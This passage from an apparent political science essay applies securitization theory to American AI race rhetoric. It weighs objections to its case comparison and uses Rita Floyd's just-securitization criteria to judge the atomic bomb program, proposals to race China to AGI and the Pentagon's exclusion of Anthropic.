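This third reading explains some recent American policy better than the other two. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, and the White House accepted voluntary promises from AI companies in September. The reading does not fit what followed the atomic bomb, when Congress imposed heavy controls. Nor does it fit the 2024 commission's request for priority defence orders or the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, because those would have given the state more power over companies. Officials who speak of a race seem to want to exempt companies from some rules while making them obey others.

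### Objections to the comparison

All seven cases involve superiority rhetoric, so they cannot show how a program would have developed without it. A better study would include military programs that officials rarely defended by naming a rival, and civilian programs that they never defended that way. The 2024 proposals are at least a failed case, which the securitization literature usually lacks. The cases are also less independent than they appear in the table. Genesis, the Pentagon strategy and the renaming all come from one administration within about ten months, and Emil Michael has a part in each. Comparing parts of the same program, such as the land vehicle and the chip research, avoids some of this problem.

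Classified budgets cause a more serious bias. Governments hide military work more often than civilian work, so the published record tends to favour the packaging reading. Applying the allocation test to the published American budget in 1944 would not have revealed the atomic bomb program. A finding of packaging is therefore provisional for China and the three American programs of 2025 and 2026. Electricity use, chip purchases and lawsuits can provide further evidence. The Anthropic case, for example, put more of the Pentagon's reasoning on the record than the department would have published by choice.

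Securitization theory alone describes how such claims work and predicts little about a given budget, so a critic could fairly say that it fits any outcome. If the program becomes military, the words were binding; if it does not, they were packaging; and if Congress refuses, the securitizing move failed. The binding and packaging readings do make predictions, provided that the analyst writes them down before looking at the accounts. In the invented example, a fall from 30 units to 10 counts against the binding reading if the rival is unchanged, no money has moved elsewhere and the weapon still works. Anyone who still argues that the rhetoric was binding in a subtler way should have to say what spending pattern would prove them wrong.

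In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Rita Floyd, who writes on the ethics of security, distinguishes "merely" rhetorical securitization, in which someone names a threat and an audience consents, from full securitization, which also requires a relevant change of behaviour. Many securitizations, she says, are only rhetorical. On her definition, an analyst who claims that a program was fully securitized has to identify what people did differently.

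### When the threat is real

The last objection is that focusing on rhetoric ignores the possibility that the speaker is right and a rival really is close to a decisive weapon. A real danger would not show whether the rhetoric was binding, because officials can use it to fund work they already wanted, and a mistaken fear of a German bomb also produced a real program. But it would affect whether exceptional measures were justified, which the four tests do not address.

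Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, adapts the philosophy of just war to this question. She sets five conditions for starting a securitization:

- An objective threat endangers the survival or essential character of something, with a sufficiently high probability.
- The thing under threat deserves protection, which for a state means that it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
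- The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it.
- The expected good exceeds the expected harm.
- Securitization has a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics.

Once securitization begins, its measures must address only the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Officials must end the measures when the threat has gone, ideally with a public declaration, and must end an unjust securitization at once.

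Floyd judges whether exceptional measures are permissible by the evidence available at the time. American officials had a good case for the atomic bomb program in 1942 because they had reason to fear a German bomb. By late November 1944, they had evidence that Germany had no bomb. Floyd's rule would then require them to end the exceptional measures unless a related new threat of the same gravity existed. Japan was still fighting, but the project's leaders were not racing to build a bomb before Japan did.

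Cooper's use of Japan fails the sincerity condition. Austin held that an insincere promise is still a promise, but Floyd argues that insincerity makes a securitization wrong even if the danger is real.

American proposals to race China to AGI do not easily meet the first condition, because losing a lead is not enough. Aschenbrenner claims that the winner could disarm everyone else. That danger would qualify if it were real, but it lies in the future and depends on disputed forecasts. *The Morality of Security* (Floyd, 2019) treats pre-emptive securitization against future threats as a separate question. A national project would also struggle to meet the last condition, since private companies are already trying to build AGI without emergency powers.

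The exclusion of Anthropic does badly on the rules of conduct, because the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement, which would have been less harmful. If the California judge is right about the motive and the D.C. Circuit is wrong, the exclusion may also fail the condition on rights.

Floyd argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that securitization becomes a duty when ordinary politics has failed and securitization is the last resort. But her standard for permitting it is so high that, by her own account, no real securitization may ever have met it.

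Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that practitioners would use her criteria. Officials often deny securitizing anything while they are doing it, and they act in moments of excitement and anxiety. He accepts that threats can be real but thinks the dispute is usually about how to interpret and respond to them.

Floyd also hopes the public could use her criteria to hold officials to account. That would be hard in a race for AGI, because much of the evidence for her first condition would be secret intelligence about a rival's laboratories.
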